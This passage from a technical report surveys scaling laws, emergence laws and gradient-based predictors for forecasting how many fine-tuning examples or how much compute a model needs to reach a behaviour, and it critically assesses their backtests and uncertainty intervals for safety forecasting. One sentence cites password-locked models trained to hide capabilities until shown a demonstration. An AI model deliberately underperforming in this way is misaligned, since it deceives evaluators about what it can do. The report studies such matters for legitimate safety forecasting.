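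*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* covers much larger models. For each of four commercial tasks, the researchers fitted a curve relating model size to the loss after training on 5,000 examples, using six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They then compared the curves with the losses of three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. The largest had 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active. The curves matched best when the researchers set each model's size to the geometric mean of the two counts, about 72 billion for the largest. The average error was 0.016 to 0.022 with the geometric mean, compared with 0.021 to 0.073 with the total or active count. They chose the geometric mean because it fit these results best, so it still needs a test on new models. Using it with the invented line from earlier would give a fine-tuning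 cost of about 500 examples for the Marin Hero Run, between the 250 and 1,000 that the two counts gave.

They also trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples. Tripling the data cut the loss by about 20% on one task and 8% on another, and these percentages hardly changed with model size. A multiplicative law like Zhang and colleagues' predicts this when the floor E is small.

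The best backtest for larger models comes from Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*. They fine-tuned five BERT models, which are small by current standards (0.5 to 86 million parameters without embeddings), to match search queries with passages. Each model trained on seven dataset sizes from 5,000 to 320,000 examples, with as many passes as it took for the loss on unseen data to reach its minimum and start rising. The lowest loss followed

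$$L_{\min} = 100.3\;N^{-0.161}\,D^{-0.206}$$

with no floor. A version fitted to the three smallest models, with at most 80,000 examples, predicted the two largest models on the two largest datasets with an average error of 4.45%.

This law implies that the number of examples needed is proportional to $N^{-0.78}$, so a model ten times larger needs about a sixth as many. Fu and Zhan also fitted a law for the number of training steps. Together, the two laws imply that a model ten times larger, trained on only the examples it needs, would use about 40% less computing power, even though each step uses ten times as much. Forecasts of examples and of compute can therefore show very different trends for the same behaviour.

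### How the cost changes with model size

| Law and setting | n* is proportional to | Doubling model size divides n* by |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues, pretrained on text | $N^{-2.1}$ | 4.3 |
| Hernandez and colleagues, pretrained on text and code | $N^{-4.0}$ | 16 |
| Zhang and colleagues, full fine-tuning | $N^{-2.4}$ to $N^{-3.5}$ | 5 to 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues, LoRA | $N^{-3.7}$ to $N^{-12.4}$ | 13 to 5,400 |
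| Fu and Zhan | $N^{-0.78}$ | 1.7 |

Different tasks and methods explain some of this spread, but the form of the equation also matters. In a multiplicative law, n* keeps falling as models grow. In an additive law, which has separate terms for model size and data, n* levels off because even an infinitely large model needs enough data to bring the data term below the target. Zhang and colleagues tried both forms and found that the additive one had a somewhat larger held-out error on the two translation tasks and a slightly smaller one on summarisation, so their results hardly settle which form to use.

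Fu and Zhan fitted both forms to the same runs, which makes it possible to compare the costs they imply for a target loss of 0.7:

| Parameters | n*, multiplicative law | n*, additive law |
|---|---|---|
| 26 million | 46,000 | 47,000 |
| 86 million | 18,000 | 28,000 |
| 1 billion | 2,700 | 17,000 |
| 10 billion | 440 | 14,000 |

At 86 million parameters, the largest size tested, the model reached a loss of 0.69 with about 20,000 examples, so the additive forecast was too high. The last two rows lie far outside the tested range and only illustrate how much the forecasts disagree. At 10 billion parameters they differ by a factor of about 30, even though both laws fit the original data well, with the additive law explaining 96% of the variation and the other 99%. An interval built from either formula alone would leave out most of this uncertainty.

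All of these tests measured errors in loss, which can mean small or huge errors in cost. At 16 billion parameters, the held-out errors that Zhang and colleagues report for full fine-tuning on German and for LoRA on Chinese are both 7% or 8% of the excess loss. With their fitted constants, those errors make n* wrong by a factor of about 1.6 for German (at a million examples) and about 19 for Chinese (at 100,000). Fu and Zhan's 4.45% error corresponds to a factor of only about 1.2, and their worst error for a held-out model size, just under 10%, to about 1.6. Fu and Zhan's results are encouraging, but they come from one family of very small models on one task.

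None of these studies compared a predicted n* with the number of examples a larger model turned out to need, and none registered an interval for fine-tuning cost. The outcomes already existed when the researchers fitted their formulas, so the results are fits and backtests of loss.

### Repeated passes and overfitting

The older laws have one variable for data, which doesn't distinguish 1,000 examples seen ten times from 10,000 seen once. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate the number of different examples, D, from the total number seen, T:

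$$L = E + (L_{\max} - E)\frac{h}{1+h}, \qquad h = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{T^{\beta}} + \frac{c\,N^{\gamma}}{D^{\delta}}$$

$L_{\max}$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three terms of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting, in which a large model memorises a small dataset. Writing h* for the value of h at the target loss, the cost is

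$$n^* = \left(\frac{c\,N^{\gamma}}{h^* - a/N^{\alpha} - b/T^{\beta}}\right)^{1/\delta}$$

In this formula, unlike the others, n* falls as model size grows and then rises again, because larger models overfit more easily. Bryant and Liu also show how to find the cheapest combination of model size, data and training that reaches a target loss, given the prices of training examples and computing power. This is close to a forecast of C*, but they illustrate it only with assumed prices and constants.

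Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests on held-out runs with more compute or more data, and they describe a way to quantify the uncertainty in the predicted losses. But all of these runs trained models from scratch. Pretraining may protect against this kind of overfitting, since the lowest loss in Fu and Zhan's experiments kept falling as models got larger, even on small datasets.

Loss and behaviour can move in opposite directions, which is a bigger problem for every law in this section. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on long worked solutions and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They held the number of training steps fixed and varied how often the examples repeated. Olmo3-7B averaged 17% after one pass over 51,200 examples and 38% after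 128 passes over 400 examples. For a threshold of 30%, n* is therefore "not reached with 51,200" under the single-pass recipe and at most 400 under the 128-pass recipe.

Loss on unseen examples kept rising as the scores improved, so a forecaster who stopped training at the lowest loss would have badly overestimated the cost. The scores improved partly because models trained for longer finished more of their answers, with 24% finished after one pass and about 89% after 32.

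*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a milder version of the same mismatch on its commercial tasks. With 5,000 examples, the loss reached its minimum within about two passes and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, while the graded quality of the answers held steady or improved.

The number of passes can also distort the trend with model size. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B beat Qwen3-4B by 4 percentage points with eight passes and by 18 points with 128, because the smaller model's score dropped sharply after too much repetition. A forecaster who measured both at 128 passes would conclude that size matters far more than it does at eight. (Cases 3 and 5 cover two related problems, the shift in the point at which an ability emerges and the curves for reinforcement learning.)

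### Whether a trend in one family holds in another

A law that works for one model family may fail for another, because fine-tuning loss also depends on architecture and pretraining data. Lin and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Tay and colleagues, which found that models of similar size and pretraining loss can perform differently after fine-tuning if they differ in depth or width. Across the 30 models that Lin and colleagues tested, which came from many organisations, the correlation between size and performance after full fine-tuning was 0.36 on translation and slightly negative on the other two tasks. Some learning curves also crossed, so which of two models needs less fine-tuning data to reach a loss threshold can depend on the threshold.

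The strongest reply is that current families resemble each other more than those 30 models did. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared three Llama models with the curves fitted to Qwen3. The Llama losses were close to the curves, but 23 of 24 were above them, and the largest misses were at 1 billion parameters. The researchers attribute the offset to the way Llama splits text into tokens. If the offset were constant, a forecaster could correct for it with a few runs on small models from the new family.

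Even a small offset in loss can matter when forecasting cost, though. On the task where tripling the data cut the loss by only 8%, a loss 5% above the curve would nearly double the number of examples needed, assuming a power law with no floor. Models with the same loss may also behave differently. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but received lower grades for their answers. Setting a threshold on the behaviour itself avoids that problem, but the forecaster then needs a curve for the behaviour as well as one for the loss.

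The evidence supports using a trend fitted within one model family, preferably across several sizes trained with the same recipe, and treating a move to another family as a separate source of error. A forecaster can estimate that error by fitting the trend in one family, predicting n* for the largest models in several others, and widening the interval to match the prediction errors. The interval would have to be even wider for a frontier model whose developer discloses neither its size nor its pretraining data.

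## Case 3: the emergence law

The laws in Case 2 assume that results improve smoothly as models grow. On some tests, though, every model below a certain strength scores no better than chance, so small models show no trend to extrapolate. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning the small models can reveal a trend. They wanted to predict how strong a model must be to do a task with prompting alone, not how much fine-tuning would cost. But their formula includes the number of fine-tuning examples, so a forecaster can solve it for that number.

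### How fine-tuning moves the point of emergence

An ability is emergent if performance stays at chance level up to some scale and then starts to rise. Snell and colleagues measure scale by pretraining loss instead of model size, because models of different sizes with the same loss tend to score about the same. They report loss in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm. A lower loss means a stronger model. The point of emergence is the loss at which performance first rises above chance.

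The researchers worked mainly with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its developers published checkpoints, copies of each model saved partway through pretraining, which can stand in for weaker models. The researchers tested the checkpoints with few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and again after fine-tuning. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss, so weaker models could do the task. More fine-tuning data raised that loss further, and at a given loss the shift was about the same for all three model sizes.

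Moving the point of emergence seems to require changing the model's parameters. On MMLU, prefix tuning, a close relative of prompt tuning, hardly moved it, and cutting the examples in the prompt from five to none had little effect either. LoRA moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did, even with the smallest possible added matrices. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability already there.

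### The formula

The law has two parts. The first is a bent line relating performance to pretraining loss L:

$$\text{Perf} = A\,\max(E(D) - L,\ 0) + B$$

B is the chance level, and E(D) is the point of emergence after fine-tuning on D examples. Performance stays at B until the loss falls below E(D), then rises with slope A. The second part describes how the point moves with the data:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{a} + C$$

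Snell and colleagues fitted and used the law as follows:

1. Take six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, all at or near chance level with few-shot prompting.
2. Fine-tune each one on the full training set and on random subsets of it, with two subsets of each size to average out noise. The smallest useful subsets often have a few hundred examples.
3. Fit A, B, k, a and C together, giving more weight to results from small subsets. An optional extra constant lets the chance level rise after fine-tuning, since a model can learn which answers are common without learning the task.
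4. Set D to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt, which is five to seven, and calculate E(D). This is the predicted point of emergence for prompting alone.
5. Draw 100,000 sets of constants from those that fit the data reasonably well (posterior sampling), and use the spread of their predictions as the interval.

Step 4 treats examples in a prompt as a very small fine-tuning set. This is crude, but moderate changes to D made little difference to the predictions.

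The sampling in step 5 is a bigger concern. It was unstable until the researchers adjusted a "temperature", which controls how far the samples may stray from the best fit. They chose the highest of several values that kept the samples centred on that fit. The interval's width therefore depends partly on this choice, and the 90% label needs checking against outcomes.

### Four backtests

The two larger models already scored above chance on four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning questions) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). The researchers fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, then compared its predictions with the point of emergence found from all three models' few-shot results.

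| Test | Predicted loss | 90% interval | Actual loss | Furthest ahead, in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |

Snell and colleagues count a prediction as successful if it is within 0.1 nats of the actual point, and all four predictions are. That tolerance is generous, because in the LLaMA 2 family, which they use later, the loss falls by 0.1 nats between the 13-billion- and 34-billion-parameter models. A successful prediction could therefore be wrong by a factor of about 2.6 in model size.

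The intervals did worse, since only two of the four contain the outcome. Well-calibrated 90% intervals would miss at least two of four outcomes about 5% of the time if the tests were independent. Intervals from a second method, which refits the law to resampled data, miss the same two outcomes. The CoLA miss is more worrying for safety because the ability appeared in weaker models than the interval covered.

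To test how far ahead the method works, the researchers removed the strongest checkpoints and refitted the law. For the earliest successful prediction, the last column of the table compares the compute used for the weakest model that performed above chance with the compute used for the strongest checkpoint in the fit. Counting the earliest success slightly overstates how far ahead the method works, because on GSM8K the prediction failed narrowly with three checkpoints removed and then succeeded with four removed.

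Predictions could also fail suddenly. On CommonsenseQA, removing the strongest checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The interval missed the true value by 0.86 nats, so it would not have alerted a reader to the failure. Removing the three smallest subset sizes also led to large errors, 0.99 nats on CommonsenseQA and 1.51 nats on CoLA.

The researchers also used these four outcomes to compare versions of the law. Versions that used D instead of its logarithm, for example, generally did worse.

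### Solving the law for the number of examples

The following derivation is not in the paper. A model with pretraining loss L leaves chance level when E(D) reaches L. Setting the two equal and solving for the number of examples gives

$$n^* = \exp\left[\left(\frac{L - C}{k}\right)^{1/a}\right]$$

for L above C. A model whose loss is already below the few-shot point needs no fine-tuning, so this law, like Lin and colleagues', allows a cost of zero.

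Because the formula for n* contains an exponential, a small error in loss can produce a large error in the predicted number of examples. Suppose k is 0.005, a is 2 and C is 1.80 (all invented values), and the model has a loss of 2.00. The law then gives about 560 examples. If the true curve is 0.1 nats higher, the model needs only about 90, and if it is 0.1 nats lower, the model needs about 2,300. A prediction of the emergence point that was off by 0.1 nats would still count as a success, but in the first case the forecast of 560 would be more than six times too high.

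A model can also score above chance on a task and still do it badly. On GSM8K, three checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model had passed the point of emergence but scored below 3%, which no developer would count as being able to do maths. Always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%.

The bent line can handle a higher threshold P*, at least on paper. The model then has to be past the point of emergence by (P* − B)/A, so the cost becomes

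$$n^*(P^*) = \exp\left[\left(\frac{L + (P^* - B)/A - C}{k}\right)^{1/a}\right]$$

If accuracy in the invented example rises by 100 percentage points per nat, reaching 15 points above chance takes about 4,300 examples, nearly eight times as many as it takes to rise above chance at all. This assumes that the slope is the same for every amount of data and stays constant well past the bend. Snell and colleagues chose a bent line because it clearly shows where emergence starts, and they did not aim to predict how performance rises afterwards.

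### Costs measured in another study

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found the same shift with different models and a different measure of scale. They fine-tuned open models released before November 2023 on multiple-choice questions from other tests. At several stages of fine-tuning, they estimated how much pretraining compute a model needed to score above chance on MMLU.

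| Fine-tuning examples | Pretraining compute at the point of emergence (operations) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

Reading the table from right to left gives the number of fine-tuning examples a model needs to perform above chance. A model pretrained with 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations needs about 64,000 examples, and one pretrained with ten times the compute needs about 6,400. Doubling the compute from the lowest value cuts the number of examples by a factor of 4, but the next fivefold increase cuts it by a factor of only 2.5. Nobody has used some of these numbers to predict the others, and they have no uncertainty intervals.

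Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that emergence depends heavily on how much a model has trained on the kind of task being tested. Developers increasingly include such tasks in pretraining data. With the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The difference disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same task data.

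This is a serious problem for anyone who fits the law to older models and applies it to a newer one. The newer model may have seen thousands of similar examples in pretraining, in which case the forecast of how many more it needs would be too high. Snell and colleagues saw a smaller version of the problem in two generations of OpenLLaMA that differed mainly in their pretraining data. The two generations rose above chance on MMLU at losses 0.09 nats apart, measured on the same text. The law correctly predicted which would do so first, but only because the researchers had fitted it to each generation separately.

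### A forecast for a model that nobody trained

Snell and colleagues made one forecast beyond existing models, on APPS, a test of difficult programming problems. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70-billion model solved 0.16%. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned all three on different amounts of APPS data and predicted that LLaMA 2 would rise above chance at a loss of 1.361, about 0.14 nats below the 70-billion model's loss. Under a scaling law for the LLaMA 2 family, a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach this loss (5th to 95th percentile: about 250 to 500 billion).

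The range spans a factor of 2, or 0.30 in log₁₀ units, which is very narrow for an extrapolation to a model more than four times larger. The resampling method gives a range of 225 to 830 billion, or 0.57 in log₁₀ units, from the same runs. The law is also fitted to only three models here. Fits to three checkpoints failed one or two of the four backtests, depending on which three the researchers used.

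Neither range includes uncertainty about converting loss into model size. The researchers read the losses of four LLaMA 2 models off a published graph and fitted a curve with a floor of 0.408. A curve refitted with a floor of 1.0 matches each loss to within 0.005 nats but raises the central forecast from 325 billion to about 465 billion parameters.

Nobody can score the forecast, because it depends on Meta training a larger LLaMA 2 on the same data, which never happened. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check it and present it as a proof of concept. The forecast is void under the rules for conditional forecasts set out earlier. Llama 3 cannot stand in for the larger LLaMA 2 because, according to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, Meta chose Llama 3's mix of pretraining data partly by testing the effect on benchmarks.

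Even a larger LLaMA 2 might not have resolved the forecast. If a 400-billion-parameter model had scored well above chance, the point of emergence would have been somewhere between 70 and 400 billion parameters, and locating it would have taken several more models. A yes-or-no forecast would have been easier to resolve. The researchers' distribution implies about a 75% chance that a 400-billion-parameter model would have scored above chance, and a single training run could have tested that, given an agreed threshold on APPS. That forecast would still have been about model size rather than fine-tuning cost.

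### Extensions and criticism

The most common complaint is that the method doesn't look far enough ahead. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a fourfold range rules out forecasts for models orders of magnitude larger. Snell and colleagues make the same point when they compare their results with OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4, made using models with as little as a thousandth of its compute (see Case 6). Those predictions were an easier problem because they covered abilities that smaller models already showed to some degree.

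*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* applies the law to SWE-bench, where models fix real bugs in software projects. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B raised the success rate from 5% to as much as 44%. The law explained 95% of the variation for Llama and 99% for Qwen. Those figures measure only fit, which is little evidence of how a larger model would perform. Guessing almost never works on SWE-bench, so a 5% success rate is already well above chance, and this may not be a prediction from before emergence.

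A deeper objection is that the point of emergence may not be a single number. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared Pythia models trained with ten different seeds at each size. The same ability appeared at different points in training for different seeds. It appeared earlier on average in larger models, and never appeared in some small ones. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models on sentences that could teach either of two grammatical rules. With one mix of data, some seeds scored about 0% and others 80% to 100%, so an average over seeds would describe neither group.

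Snell and colleagues took all the checkpoints for each fit from one pretraining run, so their intervals leave out variation between runs. A frontier model also comes from a single run. If abilities in large models are anywhere near as random as in small ones, even a perfect estimate of the average point of emergence could miss badly for that model. The evidence so far comes from small models, and the variation may shrink with size. The law also assumes that pretraining loss is enough to predict how a model will respond to fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, describe this as unclear for models of the same size.

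Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, criticizes earlier work on emergence for never scoring its predictions as forecasts, and scores forecasts for a much narrower problem. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds and recorded when each began to copy repeated patterns. An internal component that attends to the previous token always formed first, typically 975 steps earlier. From this, Howe derived a 90% interval for when copying would begin, and committed the rule to a public repository before training new models.

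The interval contained the outcome in all ten runs of a slightly wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. In further experiments, halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay, so the fixed interval would have failed at that rate. Howe replaced it with an interval proportional to the time the component took to form, and registered that too. This interval contained the outcome in all five runs at a new learning rate. Both intervals were registered and scored, but they forecast when an ability will appear within a training run that has already started. The method also needs a known early sign, and Howe notes that most abilities of concern don't have one.

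## Case 4: predicting the number of examples from 32 labelled ones

The methods in Cases 1 to 3 start from fine-tuning runs on the task, but Je and Raffel forecast how many examples a task needs without fine-tuning the model on it. The forecaster labels 32 examples, measures how each would change the model, and converts the result into a number of examples. This is attractive for dangerous behaviours because the measurement doesn't change the model.

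### Thirty learning curves

Most of Je and Raffel's 30 tasks are classification or multiple choice. They trained all the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at each of the seven training set sizes, from 50 to 5,000 examples, using a single learning rate and up to 500 steps. From each run, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out examples.

They then rescaled accuracy on every task so that 0 is the model's accuracy before fine-tuning and 1 is the higher of human accuracy and the best accuracy reached with up to 5,000 examples. A target of 90% therefore means closing 90% of the gap between the two. They plotted this score against the logarithm of the number of examples, scaled so that one example is at 0 and 5,000 at 1. The area under the curve is larger when the model needs fewer examples to learn the task. It ranged from 0.165 on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about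 a passage, to 0.770 on a test of reasoning about the order of events.

The paper's formal definition of the area averages over the number of examples, but its experiments and final formula use the logarithm of that number. With an area of 0.70 and a target of 90%, the logarithmic axis gives about 780 examples, whereas a linear axis would give about 3,900.

### From gradients to a number of examples

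The predictor relies on gradients. The gradient for an example is the direction in which moving the model's parameters changes the loss on that example fastest. If the gradients for two examples point the same way, training on one also helps with the other, so the model should need fewer examples than if the gradients conflict. Cosine similarity measures this agreement, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for unrelated directions to −1 for opposite ones.

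1. Run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and find the 10% on which it is least confident in its own answers.
2. Pick 32 of these at random and label them.
3. Compute the gradient for each one, using small LoRA matrices to save memory.
4. Take the median cosine similarity, s, over all pairs.
5. Convert s into a predicted area A with a straight line fitted to other tasks. For this model the line was roughly A = 0.310 + 0.545s.
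6. Draw a learning curve with that area and read off the number of examples at the target.

For the last step they assume a curve of the form $f(x) = x^p$, where x is the position on the scaled logarithmic axis. The area under such a curve is 1/(p + 1), so p must equal (1 − A)/A. Solving for a target y gives

$$n^* = 5000^{\,y^{A/(1-A)}}$$

A similarity of 0.165, for example, gives an area of 0.40 and a forecast of about 2,800 examples for a 90% target. A similarity of 0.716 gives an area of 0.70 and the forecast of 780 examples given above.

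The straight line predicts an area of 0.31 at a similarity of zero, but seven of the 30 tasks had smaller areas. The method will forecast too few examples for such tasks unless their gradients conflict.

### How accurate the predicted areas were

Je and Raffel tested the method by leaving out one task at a time, fitting the line to the other 29 and predicting the area for the one left out. Across the 30 tasks, the rank correlation between gradient similarity and area was 0.675. They compared the errors with those of several other predictors:

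| Basis for the predicted area | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| No improvement before 5,000 examples | 0.391 |
| The model's confidence | 0.133 |
| Size of the gradients | 0.130 |
| Average area of the other 29 tasks | 0.128 |
| Gradient similarity, random examples | 0.124 |
| Gradient similarity, low-confidence examples | 0.086 |

The fourth row is not in the paper but follows from the areas it lists. This baseline is much harder to beat than the first row, which assumes that the model learns nothing until the data runs out. Confidence and gradient size do no better than guessing the average. Gradient similarity on low-confidence examples cuts the error of that guess by about a third, a real but modest improvement.

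The abstract reports the 0.086 as "8.6% error". This is the average error in area on a scale from 0 to 1, though it is easy to misread as an error in the number of examples. The average area was 0.42, so the error is about a fifth of a typical area.

The error grew to 0.121 with only 4 labelled examples instead of 32. The line fitted to the original 30 tasks had an error of 0.109 on ten further tasks. Four of those ten require written answers, and two are mixtures of the original tasks.

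### Errors in the number of examples

The paper plots predicted against actual data sizes in a heat map, for targets from 40% to 95%, but gives no average error for these targets. Je and Raffel note that the method identifies cases where a few examples are enough.

The paper reports how many labels a team would waste by following the forecasts. At a 90% target, a team that labelled all 5,000 examples at the outset would label 2,602 too many on average. Following the forecasts reduced the excess to 701 but required about one extra training run. A team that started small and kept adding data would need five extra runs. The advantage is smaller at 95%, where the forecasts led to 1,115 unnecessary labels, compared with 1,699 for labelling everything. These figures describe a purchasing policy that corrects itself after a low forecast, so they can't be converted into log errors.

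The formula shows how large those errors could be. The table below gives the forecast for two areas and two targets, then the range that results if the true area is 0.086 higher or lower:

| Predicted area | Target | Forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 90% | 2,800 | 2,230 to 3,350 |
| 0.40 | 50% | 210 | 83 to 490 |
| 0.70 | 90% | 780 | 325 to 1,340 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 5 | 2 to 17 |

When the area is 0.70 and the target is 90%, an average-sized error in area gives a fourfold range in the predicted number of examples. The range is much narrower for a typical task at the same target, partly because the formula's maximum is 5,000 and the forecast is already close to it. At a 50% target, the same error gives a sixfold range even for a typical task.

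These ranges are narrower than 80% intervals. If the errors in area follow a bell curve, an interval of 0.086 on each side would contain the true area only about 57% of the time. An 80% interval would need about 0.138 on each side, which widens the third row's range to 140–1,700 examples. Only five of the 30 tasks had areas above 0.6, so the size of the error there is uncertain.

The assumed shape of the curve adds more error. The power curves differed from the measured ones by 8.47% on average. If the true curve were that many points above or below the assumed one at the target, the correct forecast would have been about 200 or 3,700 examples instead of 780. The difference between the curves is probably smaller near the top, because the formula and many of the measured curves reach 1 by 5,000 examples.

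### Where the formula breaks down

The formula always returns a number no higher than 5,000, even for tasks that never reach the target. On MMLU and on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Je and Raffel found that the model stayed below about 75% of human level even with 10,000 examples. Based on the accuracies they list, at least seven of the 30 tasks failed to close 90% of the gap within the 5,000-example budget. The right forecast for those tasks would have been "not reached".

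Very small numbers of examples are also a problem, and a more serious one for safety. The smallest training set had 50 examples, and 46% of the logarithmic axis lies below 50. A forecast of 5 examples therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve where nobody measured it. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, which often needed only one demonstration, would fall in this region.

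The method also needs a separate line for each model. Je and Raffel repeated the work on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B and found weaker correlations and different lines. For a 90% target, a similarity of 0.4 gives a forecast of about 1,900 examples with the Llama line, 2,000 with the Qwen line and 930 with the Mistral line. Fitting a line took roughly 200 fine-tuning runs on other tasks, though a developer would need to do this only once per model. Je and Raffel did not test whether a line fitted to a small model works for a larger one in the same family. The gradients come from the target model, so nobody can make the forecast before that model exists.

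### How narrow an honest interval can be

A better predictor than gradient similarity would shrink these ranges, but only up to a point. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, ask how well anyone could predict the final score of a fine-tuning run after watching its first c steps. They split the expected squared error of the best possible predictor into two parts:

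$$\text{risk}(c) = \text{floor} + V(c)$$

The floor is the uncertainty that would remain after watching the whole run, for example because the test is noisy. V(c) is the uncertainty about how training will turn out, which falls as the forecaster sees more of the run. The split is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any task. The more substantial claim is that V(c) eventually falls no faster than $Kc^{-\alpha}$, provided training has settled near a stable solution and its step sizes shrink in a regular way. If α is 0.5, halving V takes at least about four times as many steps.

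The researchers fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 1,500 runs per task at each length of probe (a short trial run). Their measure of remaining uncertainty fell from 29.8% after 25 steps to 11.5% after 100 and 9.7% after 200. Doubling the probe from 100 to 200 steps cost 71% more. They adjusted the measurements so that uncertainty could never rise with longer probes, which explains some of the decline's smoothness.

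The largest part differed by task. For sentiment classification, information available before training was nearly enough to predict the number of examples. For grade-school maths, much of the useful information appeared only during training. For tasks with noisy labels, the floor was high and Luo and colleagues found little benefit from probing. Je and Raffel's predictor uses only information from before the first training step, and most of their tasks are more like sentiment classification than maths, so a dangerous behaviour that involves long chains of reasoning may well be harder to forecast than their results suggest.

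*TuneAhead*, by some of the same researchers, predicts a model's final score from 14 features of the dataset and 10 from a probe, a 100-step trial run. On 370 held-out runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, its typical error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of its predictions were within 3 points of the final score. But each prediction is for one dataset of a given size, so finding n* would mean repeating the probe at several sizes.

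For a forecast registered before any training on the task, c is zero, and the interval has to cover both the floor and all of V(0). Even a forecaster who knew the average learning curve exactly could not say how a particular run would turn out. When Je and Raffel repeated their runs with two other seeds, accuracy at 500 and 1,000 examples typically changed by 1.4 to 2.8 points. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, on a task where the full gap is 50 points and the average curve has an area of 0.70. The 80% interval around 780 examples then runs from roughly 330 to 1,950, a sixfold range due to seed variation alone.

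The forecaster can narrow this range by defining the cost in the registration by the median score of five seeds. The same calculation then gives roughly 490 to 1,270 examples. This range doesn't include uncertainty about the curve itself, which is large with the gradient method.

### A backtest and a registered curve

Je and Raffel's n* is itself a fine-tuning cost, which few of the earlier studies forecast directly. But they give no interval for it, and the ± figures in their tables describe errors in area. They backtested the forecasts on tasks whose learning curves they had already measured, and in each test the target was the same model that supplied the line. They posted the paper on 31 December 2025 with the results already in it. They scored the areas and the wasted labels, but did not score the forecast costs by log error or a similar measure.

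*Train After You Measure* (Lucca, 2026) shows that registering a forecast about a learning curve needn't be expensive. Lucca fine-tuned two small models, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, to sort one person's email, using 50 to 587 labelled messages and free computing time. Before any of these runs, Lucca registered a prediction that accuracy would level off at 300 to 400 labels, meaning that another 100 labels would add less than one percentage point. The smaller model's accuracy levelled off at 300 labels and later fell. The larger model had too few data points to tell. With only 135 test emails, one changed answer moves accuracy by 0.74 points, which is close to the one-point threshold.

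Another of Lucca's predictions works as a forecast of how many labels the smaller model would need. Lucca predicted that the model would not beat a simple statistical classifier, trained on the same labels, at any training-set size tested, which amounts to a forecast of "not reached with 587". The model was behind at 200 labels but ahead by about six emails at 300. Lucca gave no probability, and the lead is well within the noise of such a small test, but the error was in the more dangerous direction because the model needed less data than predicted.

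## Case 5: compute for reinforcement learning and midtraining

Counting examples works when someone has written or collected them in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model produces its own. It attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A long run can include thousands of attempts at one problem, so the number of problems is a poor measure of the amount of training. Forecasters therefore measure fine-tuning cost in compute, C*, rather than in examples.

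### Counting the compute

The usual estimate for ordinary training is 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words). Running the model forwards takes about 2ND, and working out how to adjust it takes about 4ND. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, a company blog post, compares open models by this measure. The largest model in the open Delphi family has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, which gives 9 × 10²² operations. Marin's *About Delphi*, from the project that built the model, reports 10²³. Training it on another 10 billion tokens would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations.

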